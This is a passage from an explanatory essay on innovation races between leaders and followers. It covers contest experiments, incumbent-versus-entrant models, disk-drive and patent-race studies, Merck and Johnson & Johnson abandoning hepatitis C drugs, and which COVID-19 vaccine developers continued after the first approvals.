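In both experiments with unequal positions (Kassab and Xie's, and Klein and Schmutzler's), followers always knew how far behind they were. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, varied what players knew. Each player had to solve two puzzles in order, each by packing items worth a certain amount into a bag with a weight limit. The first player to solve both won the prize, and the other got nothing. Players could quit at any time and take an outside option.

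Some players heard immediately when their opponent solved the first puzzle, while others heard nothing until the contest was over. When everyone knew that the first puzzle had a solution, players tended to quit if they heard they were behind and to continue if they heard nothing.

In other contests, there was a 20% or 40% chance that the first puzzle had no solution, so followers learned from an opponent's success that the puzzle was solvable as well as that they were behind. Mostagir and colleagues found no evidence that this encouraged followers to stay. As the uncertainty grew, players who got no news of an opponent's success became much more likely to quit. Those who did get such news still quit mainly because they were behind.

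This is evidence against the idea that a leader's success encourages its rivals, but only in races like this one. The follower learned that a solution existed but nothing about how to find it, and there was no prize for second place. A company that can study a rival's product and sell its own version has more reason to continue.

Mostagir and colleagues also tried telling players that they would hear about their opponent's progress only at a set time. Under high uncertainty, this made players more likely to solve the first puzzle. They had a reason to wait for the news, and kept working in the meantime. Mostagir and colleagues cite mixed evidence on feedback from other studies. In one, high school runners were more likely to quit when they could follow their opponents' performance, but in another, people who fell behind in an arithmetic contest stayed in.

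Students in a laboratory have much less at stake than a company. Klein and Schmutzler's subjects earned about 50 Swiss francs on average, and an allowance of points in each round ensured that they could not end up with a loss. They also didn't have to answer to investors or lay off researchers if a project failed. Subjects tended to spend more than was optimal in theory, which economists often attribute to the pleasure of winning. Managers may feel that pleasure too, especially when spending other people's money, but a laboratory experiment cannot measure how much overspending a board of directors would allow.

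### Whether a leader has more to gain or more to lose

In the races discussed so far, the leader and the follower competed for a first product. In many industries, the leader already earns money from an existing product, which can weaken or strengthen its reason to develop the next one. Economists call a firm that sells the existing product an incumbent and a firm new to the market an entrant.

Suppose an incumbent earns 50 from the disk drive it sells now and would earn 80 from a better one. If an entrant launched the better drive instead, the entrant would earn 45 and the incumbent would earn 15.

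If no entrant is close to succeeding, the incumbent gains only 30 from the better drive, because it gives up the 50 it already earns. An entrant has no existing profit to give up, so it gains the full 45. If development costs 40, the entrant would invest and the incumbent would wait. The incumbent's weaker incentive is called the replacement effect, and it is central to a patent race model that Reinganum published in 1983.

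Gilbert and Newbery argued the opposite in 1982. Suppose both firms can bid for a patent on the better drive, and the entrant will get it if the incumbent does not. The incumbent now earns 80 if it wins the patent and 15 if it loses, so it would pay up to 65. The entrant would pay at most 45. The incumbent wins because a monopolist earns more than two competing firms together, here 80 rather than 60. The incumbent therefore has a reason to preempt, paying to keep its rival out.

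The arguments differ in how certain the incumbent is that someone will replace its product soon. In Gilbert and Newbery's case, the old profit will disappear whatever the incumbent does. In Reinganum's model, nobody knows when the discovery will come, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until then. Suppose the new drive makes the old one worthless, so whoever launches it earns 80 and the other firm earns nothing. Both firms then gain 80 by winning, but the incumbent also loses 50 of existing profit when the discovery comes, so it has less reason to hurry than its rival.

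In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds that the replacement effect disappears if any firm can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance. If the incumbent does less research, outsiders can do more, so holding back does not protect its old product for long. The incumbent then has more reason to invest than any outsider. Etro adds that if leadership keeps changing hands, there is probably some barrier to entry.

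### Disk drive makers that were behind innovated more

Disk drive manufacturers competed to store more data in a given area of disk, so researchers could measure who was ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, as Reinganum's work predicts. He controlled for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering or leaving the industry.

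This result may have causes other than rivalry. Catching up may be easier than advancing the technology, because a follower can buy the same components as the leader or hire its engineers. A leader that has just launched a drive may also be between products when its rivals launch theirs. But Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and where there were many entrants. Such firms have less reason to base their decisions on what one particular rival is doing. If the pattern came only from easy imitation, it should have been about as strong for these firms, so at least part of it probably comes from rivalry.

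In the disk drive industry during the 1970s and 1980s, firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while firms further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) used data on disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study the related question of why incumbents moved to a new type of drive later than entrants. Incumbents may have delayed because they feared losing sales of their old drives, faced higher costs, or saw little threat from rivals. To separate these explanations, Igami estimated a model in which firms consider both their own future profits and their rivals' decisions.

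Igami's 2013 draft attributes at least 51% of the incumbents' delay to the replacement effect. Their strong reasons to preempt rivals and substantially lower development costs can't explain the rest, since both should have made them faster than entrants. One possible explanation is Clayton Christensen's argument in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the book that gave the paper its title, that successful firms neglect new products because their existing customers don't want them yet.

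The 51% estimate depends on the model describing firms' choices correctly. It also compares incumbents with entrants during a change of product. A follower that already sells the old drive has its own profits to protect, so the replacement effect may slow it too.

Leaders were harder to displace once a type of drive had matured. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997, found that small firms sold their own products when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations, they licensed their improvements to others, and the established leaders stayed in front. A small firm could therefore keep doing research without trying to overtake the leaders, but it would appear to have given up if only finished products were counted.

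The number of global disk drive manufacturers later fell from a dozen to three over 20 years (Igami and Uetake, 2016). But companies disappeared through mergers, and a merger doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer's lead had discouraged the acquired firm from research.

### Companies that lose a patent race by a few months

Evidence from patents covers many more industries. The US patent office usually keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two companies can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers filed an application that included a technique for identifying events in the heart. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. The examiner refused part of Pacesetter's claim because of the earlier application, but both companies received patents.

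Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-on Innovation?*, searched more than four million patent office documents for refusals like this one. They found that 10–11% of patents were in a race. The share was 15.7% in computing and 4.9% in biotechnology.

A company that files first may be better at research, so Thompson and Kuhn focused on pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other. Over that short a period, an attorney's illness could decide who files first. The largest companies won about half of these races, as they would if the order were mostly luck.

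In these close races, 33% of losers and 18% of winners abandoned their applications. (Across all the races, with gaps of up to 18 months, about 12% of winners did.) When both companies received patents, the winner did 14% more follow-on research than the loser, judging by how often its later patents cited the original one. The losers' later patents were also less similar to the original invention, which suggests they were looking for a way around the winner's patent.

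Most losers therefore continued, but the comparison does not show how much losing discouraged them, because winning may have encouraged the winners to do more. It also leaves out losers that abandoned their applications, so the true difference could be larger. Thompson and Kuhn found no effect on total research spending. They expected this because a large company wins some races and loses others at the same time.

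We can't use these patents to count the companies that quit early, because a follower that gave up before filing never appears in the data. The patents also don't refute the model in which a one-day head start is enough to make a rival quit, because many of these companies didn't know anyone was ahead of them.

### Why the same lead stops one follower and not another

A follower's chances depend on the size of the gap relative to how much luck can still affect the result. In Klein and Schmutzler's contest, if both students make the same effort in the second period, a follower who is 20 points behind wins 31% of the time and one who is 80 points behind wins 2% of the time. Kassab and Xie's race involves no luck, so a follower who is two points behind can never catch up if the leader matches every purchase. A disk drive maker could close a gap with one good product unless it was several products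 behind.

An early lead also matters more when there is a single prize at the end, because it affects everything the players can still win. Separate prizes give the follower a fresh start. Most industries are in between, because each product earns its own sales but experience carries over to the next one. Klein and Schmutzler also tested a version like this, with a prize in each period and first-period scores that counted toward the second, and found that leaders and followers behaved similarly. If less of the lead had carried over, followers might have worked harder than leaders, as the lagging firms in Lerner's study did, although companies may not share the students' desire for revenge.

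Mostagir and colleagues' contest was also winner-takes-all, and followers could earn something by leaving it. Pacesetter, by contrast, could still get a narrower patent, and a disk drive maker that missed one generation could compete in the next.

The disk drive industry was unusually favorable to followers in that a new generation of drives came out every few years. Lerner chose the industry because he expected racing to be easier to detect there. His results cannot show what a follower would do if the leader's first product met most of the need and customers had little reason to buy another.

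## Why rivals withdrew from hepatitis C drugs

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver and can lead to liver failure or cancer. After 2011, drug companies replaced treatments that often failed with pills that cured nearly everyone who took them. Cured patients had little reason to buy a second cure, and two of the world's largest drug companies then stopped developing new hepatitis C drugs.

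### How Gilead overtook the leaders of 2011

For decades, hepatitis C patients took injections and pills for a year, with flu-like side effects, and barely half of them recovered, according to *FDA Approves New Drug to Treat All Forms of Hepatitis C* (Johnson, 2017). In 2011, Merck launched Victrelis, and Vertex launched Incivek, which it had developed with Johnson & Johnson. Newer drugs soon made both obsolete. Merck decided to stop selling Victrelis in the US three months after Vertex withdrew Incivek there, according to AJMC, a health-care news outlet.

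Gilead Sciences made the newer drugs. Its drug Sovaldi, which US regulators approved in December 2013, cut treatment from as long as 48 weeks to as little as 12, according to Gilead's 2017 annual report (*Form 10-K*). Harvoni, a single daily pill for the most common type of the virus in the US, followed in October 2014. Gilead's pills cured more than 90% of patients. A course of Harvoni cost up to $94,500, and insurers at first paid only for the sickest patients. Even so, combined sales of the two drugs were $12.4 billion in 2014 and $19.1 billion in 2015, according to Fierce Pharma's *Gilead's hep C juggernaut continues in Q4, even as U.S. sales fall*.

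Merck and Johnson & Johnson were among the leaders in 2011, and they did not give up straight away when Gilead overtook them. Johnson & Johnson launched another drug, Olysio, at around the same time as Sovaldi, and sold more than $2.3 billion of it in 2014. That year Merck paid about $3.9 billion for Idenix Pharmaceuticals, mainly to get an experimental drug later named uprifosbuvir. It belonged to the same class as Sovaldi, which blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Sovaldi's success was therefore good evidence that uprifosbuvir could work, and Sovaldi's sales showed how much a cure could earn.

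By 2016, Olysio's sales had fallen to $106 million, BioPharma Dive reported. Merck had more success with Zepatier, a separate drug that US regulators approved in January 2016, but the market was already crowded. By August 2017, Gilead had four hepatitis C drugs on sale, AbbVie had three and Merck had one.

### The withdrawals of September 2017

Johnson & Johnson withdrew first. On 11 September, its subsidiary Janssen (2017) announced that it would stop developing JNJ-4178, a three-drug combination in Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a limited number of patients. Janssen would finish those trials but not start the larger, more expensive Phase 3 trials that regulators normally require. Janssen said it was stopping because a growing number of highly effective treatments already met the medical need. It would work instead on hepatitis B, a different virus that affects more than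 250 million people and had no comparable cure.

Merck (2017) followed on 29 September, when it stopped developing two combinations that contained uprifosbuvir and had also reached Phase 2. Merck based its decision on the trial data so far, the changing market and the growing number of treatments, including its own Zepatier, which it would continue to sell and study.

Merck had already cut the value of uprifosbuvir in its accounts by $2.9 billion in February, leaving it at $240 million. It blamed changes to the drug's profile and lower expectations for prices and the size of the market. It said the drug's safety and effectiveness were not the reason, and that trials would continue, according to BioCentury's *Merck uprifosbuvir news* (2017).

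Merck had already spent the money on Idenix by then, so the write-down was not the cost of quitting. The $240 million valuation is more informative about Merck's decision. Companies usually value an unfinished drug by estimating its future earnings and subtracting the remaining costs, so a positive value suggests that Merck still expected a small gain from continuing. By September it no longer did. In the meantime, AbbVie had won approval for a faster and cheaper treatment, and Merck had reviewed more of its own data. Either could have eliminated such a small expected gain.

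### Cured patients left the market

One explanation for both withdrawals is that the first cures left fewer patients to treat. Gilead's sales of hepatitis C drugs fell almost as quickly as they had risen.

| Year | Gilead's hepatitis C sales | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $12.4 billion | | |
| 2015 | $19.1 billion | +54% | First full year of Harvoni |
| 2016 | $14.8 billion | −22% | Lower sales of Harvoni and Sovaldi |
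| 2017 | $9.1 billion | −38% | More competition, fewer patients starting treatment |
| 2018 | $3.7 billion | about −60% | Lower prices, more competition, fewer patients starting treatment |

Gilead (2015) reported that about 90,000 patients in the US and Europe started taking Sovaldi or Harvoni in the first three months of 2015. Many Americans with the virus had been waiting for the new drugs, and once they had been treated, fewer people came forward each quarter. Gilead dates the decline in new patients to the second quarter of 2015, more than two years before its rivals withdrew.

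The sales figures exaggerate this effect, because Gilead was also losing customers to competitors and charging less. The effect is clearer in Japan, where Gilead launched Harvoni in September 2015. Gilead's sales of hepatitis C drugs there fell from $2.5 billion in 2016 to $692 million in 2017, which the company attributes mainly to lower volumes rather than lower prices. Competition explains some of the decline, but the total number of patients starting treatment with any company's drug had also fallen.

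Yet most people with the virus had not been cured. AbbVie (2017) estimated that about 3.4 million Americans still had chronic hepatitis C in 2017. Even if all 90,000 patients in that busy quarter had been American, treating everyone at the same pace would have taken more than nine years. The companies were running out of patients who were easy to reach. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for decades, so many people did not know they had it, and others could not get their insurer to pay for treatment.

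Although others expected the market to shrink, a research firm forecast in August 2017 that worldwide sales of hepatitis C drugs would rise from $13.5 billion in 2016 to $33.5 billion in 2022 (Keown, 2017, *Merck & Co. Terminates Hep C Development Programs*). That forecast was hard to trust because Gilead alone had sold more than $13.5 billion of these drugs in 2016.

### The existing drugs were hard to beat

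By 2017, standard treatments lasted 8 to 12 weeks and cured about 92% to 100% of patients, according to Janssen. That left new drugs almost no room to compete on cure rates.

Proving a small improvement is expensive too. Suppose the standard treatment cures 95% of patients and a new one cures 98%. By a common statistical formula, a trial would need about 580 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When the old treatment cured only half of patients, a trial of a drug that cured 95% would have needed only about 12 in each group. (Regulators would still have wanted a larger trial to check for side effects.)

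A company could avoid this problem by showing that its drug was about as good as the others and then competing on price or length of treatment. But that was difficult because most commercial insurers, Johnson reported, had agreed not to cover rival drugs in return for discounts of up to 50%. A late entrant would have to persuade an insurer to change its deal before most of that insurer's patients could use the new drug.

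Prices were also falling. AbbVie's new treatment, Mavyret, had a list price of $26,400 for an eight-week course. The highest list price for Gilead's Harvoni was $94,500, or about $47,000 after a 50% discount. A company that launched a similar drug after Mavyret could expect to earn little more than half of what Gilead had earned per patient even after that discount, and it would have fewer patients to treat.

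### The later drugs may not have been good enough

Merck's own statement suggests that disappointing results contributed to its decision, since it listed the Phase 2 data first. It did not publish the cure rates in that announcement. Keown suggests that the trials may have shown Merck's combinations to be less effective than the drugs already on sale. (Merck would also cite weak trial results when it dropped its COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.)

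The evidence against Johnson & Johnson's combination is weaker. Achillion Pharmaceuticals, which had licensed one of the three drugs to Janssen, said that early Phase 2 results showed a 100% cure rate after six weeks of treatment, two weeks less than Mavyret. *Merck Abandons New Hepatitis C Drugs Amid Crowded Market* (Lombardo, 2017) reports that analysts described the results as good but not competitive. Achillion had an interest in defending the drug, and its shares fell by more than 23% on the news. Early trials are also usually small, so the 100% cure rate might not have been repeated in Phase 3.

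After Janssen ended the licence, Achillion did not try to continue alone. It had praised the results and had almost $370 million in cash, but it chose to concentrate on drugs for other diseases. That choice is more revealing than its statement, and it fits a problem with the market better than a problem with the drug. However, Achillion owned only one of the three ingredients and would have struggled to finish the combination without its partner.

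The effects of weak data and strong competitors on Merck's decision are hard to separate, because companies judge a drug against what is already on sale. A combination that cured 90% of patients in 12 weeks would have been a breakthrough in 2012 but a commercial failure in 2017. Companies may also prefer to blame the market, since that sounds better to investors than a disappointing drug, which makes Merck's mention of its trial data more believable. Johnson & Johnson seems to have left mainly because of the market, and Merck because of both the market and its data.

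### Why AbbVie carried on

AbbVie faced the same shrinking market and launched Mavyret anyway. US regulators approved it on 3 August 2017, five weeks before Johnson & Johnson withdrew.

AbbVie was much closer to finishing its drug. It had already tested Mavyret on more than 2,300 patients in nine trials across 27 countries, and the drug cured 98% of those who took it for the recommended time. AbbVie had already spent nearly all the development money, so it mainly had to pay for making and selling the drug. Johnson & Johnson and Merck still had to fund Phase 3 trials, with no guarantee of approval. By the break-even condition, the remaining market could be large enough to justify AbbVie's remaining costs but not theirs.

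Mavyret was also the first eight-week treatment for all six main types of the virus, although only for patients who had not been treated before and did not have cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). Gilead's Epclusa also worked against all six types but took 12 weeks (Fortune, 2017). AbbVie estimated that up to 95% of American patients could use Mavyret, including those who needed a longer course.

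The low price gave insurers a reason to reconsider their deals with Gilead. AbbVie said it would first seek coverage from the public programmes for older people (Medicare), people on low incomes (Medicaid) and veterans (the Veterans Administration). Gilead later found that prices for all hepatitis C treatments had moved toward the price of an eight-week course.

AbbVie probably benefited from already selling two other hepatitis C drugs, because it knew the doctors and insurers it would be dealing with. Mavyret would take sales from those drugs, but Gilead and Merck were likely to take those sales anyway, so the replacement effect gave AbbVie little reason to wait.

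AbbVie's success then reduced what any later entrant could expect to earn. Analysts at the investment bank Leerink expected the two withdrawals to stop the slide in prices and leave AbbVie and Gilead with a stable duopoly, Lombardo reported. But Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell by about 60% the following year, partly because of lower prices. Some of that fall reflected the gradual effect of Mavyret's launch on contracts with insurers, so it doesn't show that the withdrawals had no effect on prices. In 2025, Gilead's entire liver-disease business had sales of $3.2 billion, and Gilead reported that its hepatitis C prices had fallen again.

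AbbVie kept improving Mavyret after its rivals left. In September 2019, US regulators approved shortening treatment from 12 weeks to eight for previously untreated patients whose livers still worked despite cirrhosis (AbbVie, 2019). This cost much less than developing a new drug, and AbbVie already had sales that could benefit from it.

### What patients lost and gained

Patients may have lost a shorter treatment. If Johnson & Johnson's six-week combination had worked as well in larger trials, it would have cut treatment from eight weeks to six. A shorter course can be easier to finish, which matters for people with unstable housing or little contact with doctors. But for most patients, the two-week difference was much less important than getting treatment at all.

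More competitors might also have pushed prices down further. In *FPC Welcomes FDA Approval of AbbVie's New Pangenotypic HCV Combination Mavyret* (2017), the Fair Pricing Coalition expected Mavyret's lower price to make treatment more affordable and lead insurers to restrict it less. Another low-priced drug could have helped in the same way, but neither Johnson & Johnson nor Merck had promised a low price, and their drugs were still years from approval.

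Withdrawing from hepatitis C let Johnson & Johnson spend its money and researchers' time on hepatitis B. Achillion also moved to diseases with fewer treatments. These projects could easily fail, but a success would help patients who had no good alternative.

### Why weight-loss drugs left more for followers

A patient cured by Harvoni no longer needs a hepatitis C drug, but people who take semaglutide, the first successful weight-loss drug, remain potential customers for its rivals. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide for weight loss as Wegovy, which won US approval in 2021. It reduces appetite, but people tend to regain weight after stopping, so many need to take it for years.

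A leader that sells a cure leaves fewer customers for its rivals. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 40 more develop it each year, and the leader treats a quarter of those waiting each year. If its product is a cure, a follower that enters the market after four years finds about 430 patients left. If patients must keep taking the product, the follower can compete for all 1,160, though some will be reluctant to switch. Falling prices would hurt the follower in both cases.

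Rivals had other reasons to enter the weight-loss market. Far more people have obesity than hepatitis C, and the first drugs left plenty of room for improvement, since they caused nausea and many patients wanted a pill instead of an injection. Eli Lilly's Zepbound won US approval in 2023 and produced more weight loss than Wegovy in a direct comparison. Unlike Merck, Pfizer kept investing after a setback. In April 2025, it stopped developing its weight-loss pill danuglipron after a trial participant showed signs of a possible liver injury. Later that year, it agreed to pay up to about $10 billion for Metsera, a company with other weight-loss drugs in development.

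## COVID-19 vaccine developers after the first approvals

Several COVID-19 vaccine developers had orders worth more than a billion dollars each before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work. Merck and Johnson & Johnson had no advance orders for the hepatitis C drugs they abandoned. In December 2020, US regulators authorised the first two COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna. Both were about 95% effective, which left little room for improvement, yet the four other developers with large US orders all continued developing theirs.

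### Orders placed before anyone had succeeded

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up vaccine development and production, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditor, officials backed six vaccines that used three technologies, so that a problem with one technology would not stop them all. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries genetic instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. US regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine.

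The table combines purchase contracts listed by the Congressional Research Service (2020) with the totals in its report *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2022). The Sanofi/GSK order is from the agency's March 2021 list.

| Developer | Early US order | Price per dose | All US awards by February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 100 million doses, $1.9 billion | about $19 | $12 billion |
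| Moderna | 200 million doses, $3.1 billion | about $16 | $9.6 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | 100 million doses, $1 billion | $10 | $2 billion |
| AstraZeneca | 300 million doses, $1.2 billion | $4 | $1.6 billion |
| Novavax | 100 million doses, $1.6 billion | $16 | $1.6 billion |
| Sanofi/GSK | 100 million doses, $2.04 billion | about $20 | $2 billion |

A company that finished late could still earn a lot from these orders. Novavax, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, had a contract worth nearly as much per dose as Pfizer's. Prices were much lower in poorer countries. COVAX, an international scheme that supplied many of them, had contracts with 11 manufacturers for more than 4 billion doses, at an average of about $3 each.

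Finishing first still paid much better. Pfizer and Moderna received three quarters of the roughly $29 billion that the US had awarded by February 2022, because the government kept ordering more of the vaccines that already worked. The early orders gave slower developers a financial incentive to finish, but not an equal share of later sales.

### Paying for factories or promising to buy

Governments can keep a follower in the race by paying some of its costs or by promising to buy what it makes. Pfizer accepted only a promise to buy and built its factories at its own risk. Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi/GSK also received money for development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

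*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a government wants many developers to invest, covering their costs is usually cheaper than promising prizes for success. Suppose two developers each have 40 left to spend, and one has a 50% chance of success and the other 20%. A government that can't tell them apart has to offer each a prize of 200, because the weaker developer needs that much to break even, although the stronger one would continue for 80. The government would pay 140 on average, compared with 80 if it covered both developers' costs.

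A developer that risks none of its own money might accept funding for a hopeless project, though. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend paying most but not all of the cost in advance, and adding a reward for fast delivery.

Followers particularly need this help with building factories. *Preparing for a Pandemic* says that companies normally wait for trial results before expanding production, and *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* notes that companies unlikely to finish first have little reason to build early. But if they wait, a vaccine that passes its trials may arrive too late to be much use.

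### Why Queensland and Merck stopped

The University of Queensland and its manufacturing partner CSL stopped developing their vaccine on 11 December 2020, in the same week that US regulators authorised Pfizer's. The timing was a coincidence. They stopped because trial participants had produced enough antibodies against part of the vaccine to interfere with some HIV tests, according to Scimex's *UQ COVID vaccine abandoned after HIV antibody positives* (2020). That part was a fragment of an HIV protein, which held the coronavirus protein in shape and couldn't infect anyone. The trial of 216 people otherwise found a strong immune response and no serious side effects.

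Redesigning the vaccine would have taken about another year. Medical Xpress' *Australian Covid vaccine dropped over false positive HIV result* (2020) reported that the government instead ordered more vaccine from AstraZeneca and Novavax. CSL was already making about 30 million doses of AstraZeneca's. These alternatives may have influenced Queensland's decision not to spend the extra year fixing the problem, but they did not cause the problem. The project ended despite Australia's order for 51 million doses, worth about $1 billion.

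Merck stopped developing both its vaccines, V590 and V591, on 25 January 2021 (Merck, 2021). In early trials, both produced weaker immune responses than natural infection or other companies' vaccines. The comparison with natural infection suggests that Merck might have stopped even if no rival had succeeded. Fierce Biotech's *Merck cans both its COVID-19 vaccines due to weak clinical data* points out that comparisons with other companies' trials are less reliable because laboratories may measure immune responses differently.

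The leaders had also undermined Merck's strategy. According to BioPharma Dive, Merck announced its vaccine plans only in May 2020, reportedly after the University of Oxford turned down its approach, and chose established technologies over mRNA even though it was an investor in Moderna. It hoped to overtake the leaders with a single-dose vaccine that was easier to distribute. Improving a modest vaccine was much less attractive once two others were 95% effective.

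Merck also had less reason to persist than the companies in the table. The US had put only $38 million into developing V590 and had not ordered any doses. Merck could use its money and factories for two COVID-19 treatments instead, and the US had already ordered up to 100,000 doses of one of them. Its partner on V590, the research nonprofit IAVI (2021), said research on the underlying technology would continue.

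### Sanofi stopped one vaccine and continued with another

Sanofi had two COVID-19 vaccines and dropped the one with the more promising early results. On 28 September 2021, Sanofi (2021) confirmed that it would not take its mRNA vaccine into Phase 3. It cited public health needs and said it expected there to be enough mRNA vaccine without its own. In the mRNA vaccine's early trials, 91% to 100% of participants had developed neutralising antibodies, which can block the virus, according to PMLive's *Sanofi refocuses COVID-19 efforts away from mRNA*.

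Sanofi may have had technical doubts as well. In a separate announcement that day, Sanofi (2021) compared the vaccine's side effects with those of other "unmodified" mRNA vaccines and said it was moving to modified mRNA, the type that Pfizer and Moderna used. In June, the German company CureVac had reported that its unmodified mRNA vaccine was only about 48% effective. Sanofi did not give CureVac's result as a reason for stopping, but that result would have made a large trial look riskier than the antibody results alone suggested.

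Sanofi's other vaccine, a protein vaccine developed with GSK, had a worse start. Sanofi (2020) reported that the immune response in older adults was too weak, so the companies had to change the formula and run another mid-stage trial. By September 2021, however, that vaccine was in Phase 3 and had the US order for 100 million doses. The mRNA vaccine still needed a Phase 3 trial and would have competed with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and possibly Sanofi's protein vaccine.

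Sanofi ran both projects, and both faced the same leaders, so a general shortage of money or excessive caution doesn't easily explain why it dropped only one. The remaining costs and the existing purchase order explain the choice better. Sanofi also had other work for its mRNA researchers and assigned them to flu, future pandemics and other diseases.

### Novavax finished, but demand had moved on

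Novavax had stronger reasons to finish than the followers that stopped. By March 2021, its vaccine had shown about 96% efficacy in preliminary results, matching the leaders' vaccines. It could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, while Pfizer's needed a freezer at −60°C or below for long-term storage. Novavax also had a large US order.

Manufacturing problems delayed Novavax's vaccine by more than a year. European regulators authorised it in December 2021, and US regulators followed in July 2022. By then, the US had bought more than a billion doses from Pfizer and Moderna, and it initially bought only 3.2 million from Novavax. An advance contract had helped Novavax finish the vaccine, but most Americans who wanted a vaccine had already had one.

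### Testing a new vaccine when a good one exists

A first vaccine also makes it harder to test the next. Researchers usually give half the participants a placebo and compare how many people in each group get ill. Once a good vaccine is available, it is hard to justify asking people to risk going without it. Some companies wanted to offer their placebo groups the vaccine before the planned two years of follow-up were over, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials*. i-Base, an HIV information charity, argued that participants should be able to find out which injection they had received if Britain's health service offered them a vaccine.

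Comparing the new vaccine with an existing one avoids this problem but, as with hepatitis C drugs, requires many more people. Suppose 1% of people on a placebo would get COVID-19 during a trial and a new vaccine prevents 95% of cases. In a trial of 30,000 people, about 150 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group would get ill, a clear difference. If the comparison group received an equally good vaccine instead of a placebo, each group would have about 8 cases, far too few to show that the new vaccine was as good.

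Even a loose comparison would need about 130,000 participants. By a standard formula, researchers would have to observe about 65 cases to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the new vaccine allowed twice as many cases as the old one. A company that had budgeted for the placebo trial would need more than four times as many people.

Novavax had started its trials early enough to use placebos, and it later gave the vaccine to the placebo group and a placebo to the vaccine group. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who had received the vaccine first, so researchers could continue comparing the groups. For newer vaccines, regulators accepted a cheaper alternative called immunobridging, which compares the antibody levels a new vaccine produces with those produced by an authorised one. European regulators approved a vaccine from the French company Valneva in June 2022 based on such a comparison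 with AstraZeneca's vaccine.

Immunobridging, which compares the antibody response to a new vaccine with the response to an approved one, needs at most a few thousand people, because researchers can measure antibodies in every participant instead of waiting for a few to get ill. The leader's success can therefore reduce a follower's testing costs, provided that regulators accept antibodies as a guide to protection. Antibodies are only one part of the immune response, so a vaccine that relies more on other parts could do badly in this comparison and still protect people well.

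### How many developers were worth funding

Ahuja and colleagues also estimated how many vaccines a government should have backed before it knew which would work. They describe their calculation in *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). Each vaccine's chance of success was the product of four probabilities:

- 90% that any COVID-19 vaccine was feasible
- 80% for established technologies, 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA vaccines
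- 80% that the particular version of the technology would work
- between 14% for a vaccine not yet tested in people and 50% for one in Phase 3

In the model, an mRNA vaccine in Phase 3 had a 22% chance of success. These estimates were low partly because success also required producing the vaccine quickly on a large scale. Similar vaccines tended to fail together in the model, so backing several technologies was safer than backing several versions of one.

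The model's assumptions were that early funding would bring each successful vaccine forward by three months, that factories cost $10 for each course of vaccine they could produce in a year, and that treatments and other measures would halve the harm from the pandemic before vaccines arrived. Ahuja and colleagues later called the last assumption too optimistic.

On these assumptions, the US should have funded 27 vaccines, at a cost of $170 per American for an expected benefit of $923. The best number fell to 12 if factories cost four times as much, and rose to 30 if funding saved six months. Half the budget would have paid for 18 vaccines and delivered 84% of the benefit. The other $85 per person was still worth spending, since it added about $148 of benefit.

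Ahuja and colleagues say their estimates of the vaccines' chances of success look modestly pessimistic in hindsight. As of January 2021, Queensland's was the only vaccine with substantial investment that had definitely failed. In their model, a government chooses all its vaccines at once, so it can't learn from the first ones before deciding on the rest. The model supports funding many developers at the start, but it can't show how many were still worth funding once two had succeeded.

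By then, governments needed additional doses more than insurance against every vaccine failing. GAO reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses in the US by the end of January 2021, less than a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that raising the world's capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society, but would have brought companies only about $30 billion in revenue. A follower that considered only its own profits could therefore quit while its vaccine was still worth far more to society than it cost.

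Some of that extra supply could come from followers that had stopped developing their own vaccines. CSL made AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Merck agreed in March 2021 to help make Johnson & Johnson's. But a factory built for one technology may not suit another, and Pfizer had to build new facilities for its mRNA vaccine. A follower with a different technology could use equipment and suppliers that the leaders couldn't.

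Followers also provided some protection if a leading vaccine failed or proved hard to use. AstraZeneca had the largest early US order by number of doses, but US regulators had not authorised its vaccine by February 2022. Single-dose vaccines and those that could be kept in a refrigerator were easier to deliver in places with few clinics or freezers. New variants were a weaker reason to keep funding followers, because all six US-backed vaccines targeted the same part of the virus, so a variant that escaped one could easily make the others less effective. Pfizer and Moderna could also update their own vaccines.

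The value of another vaccine fell as supply grew. By February 2022, manufacturers were producing about 1.5 billion doses a month, but only 5.5% of people in low-income countries had completed their vaccination. By then, global health experts saw unequal distribution as the main problem. Another vaccine could help if it was cheaper or easier to transport, but one that only matched the leaders would add little. *Which roads lead to access?* reports that only 14 of the 52 COVID-19 vaccines listed by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had approvals, purchase agreements and deliveries to at least two countries on record by the end of 2022.

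## Rival states after the first atomic bomb and the first Moon landing

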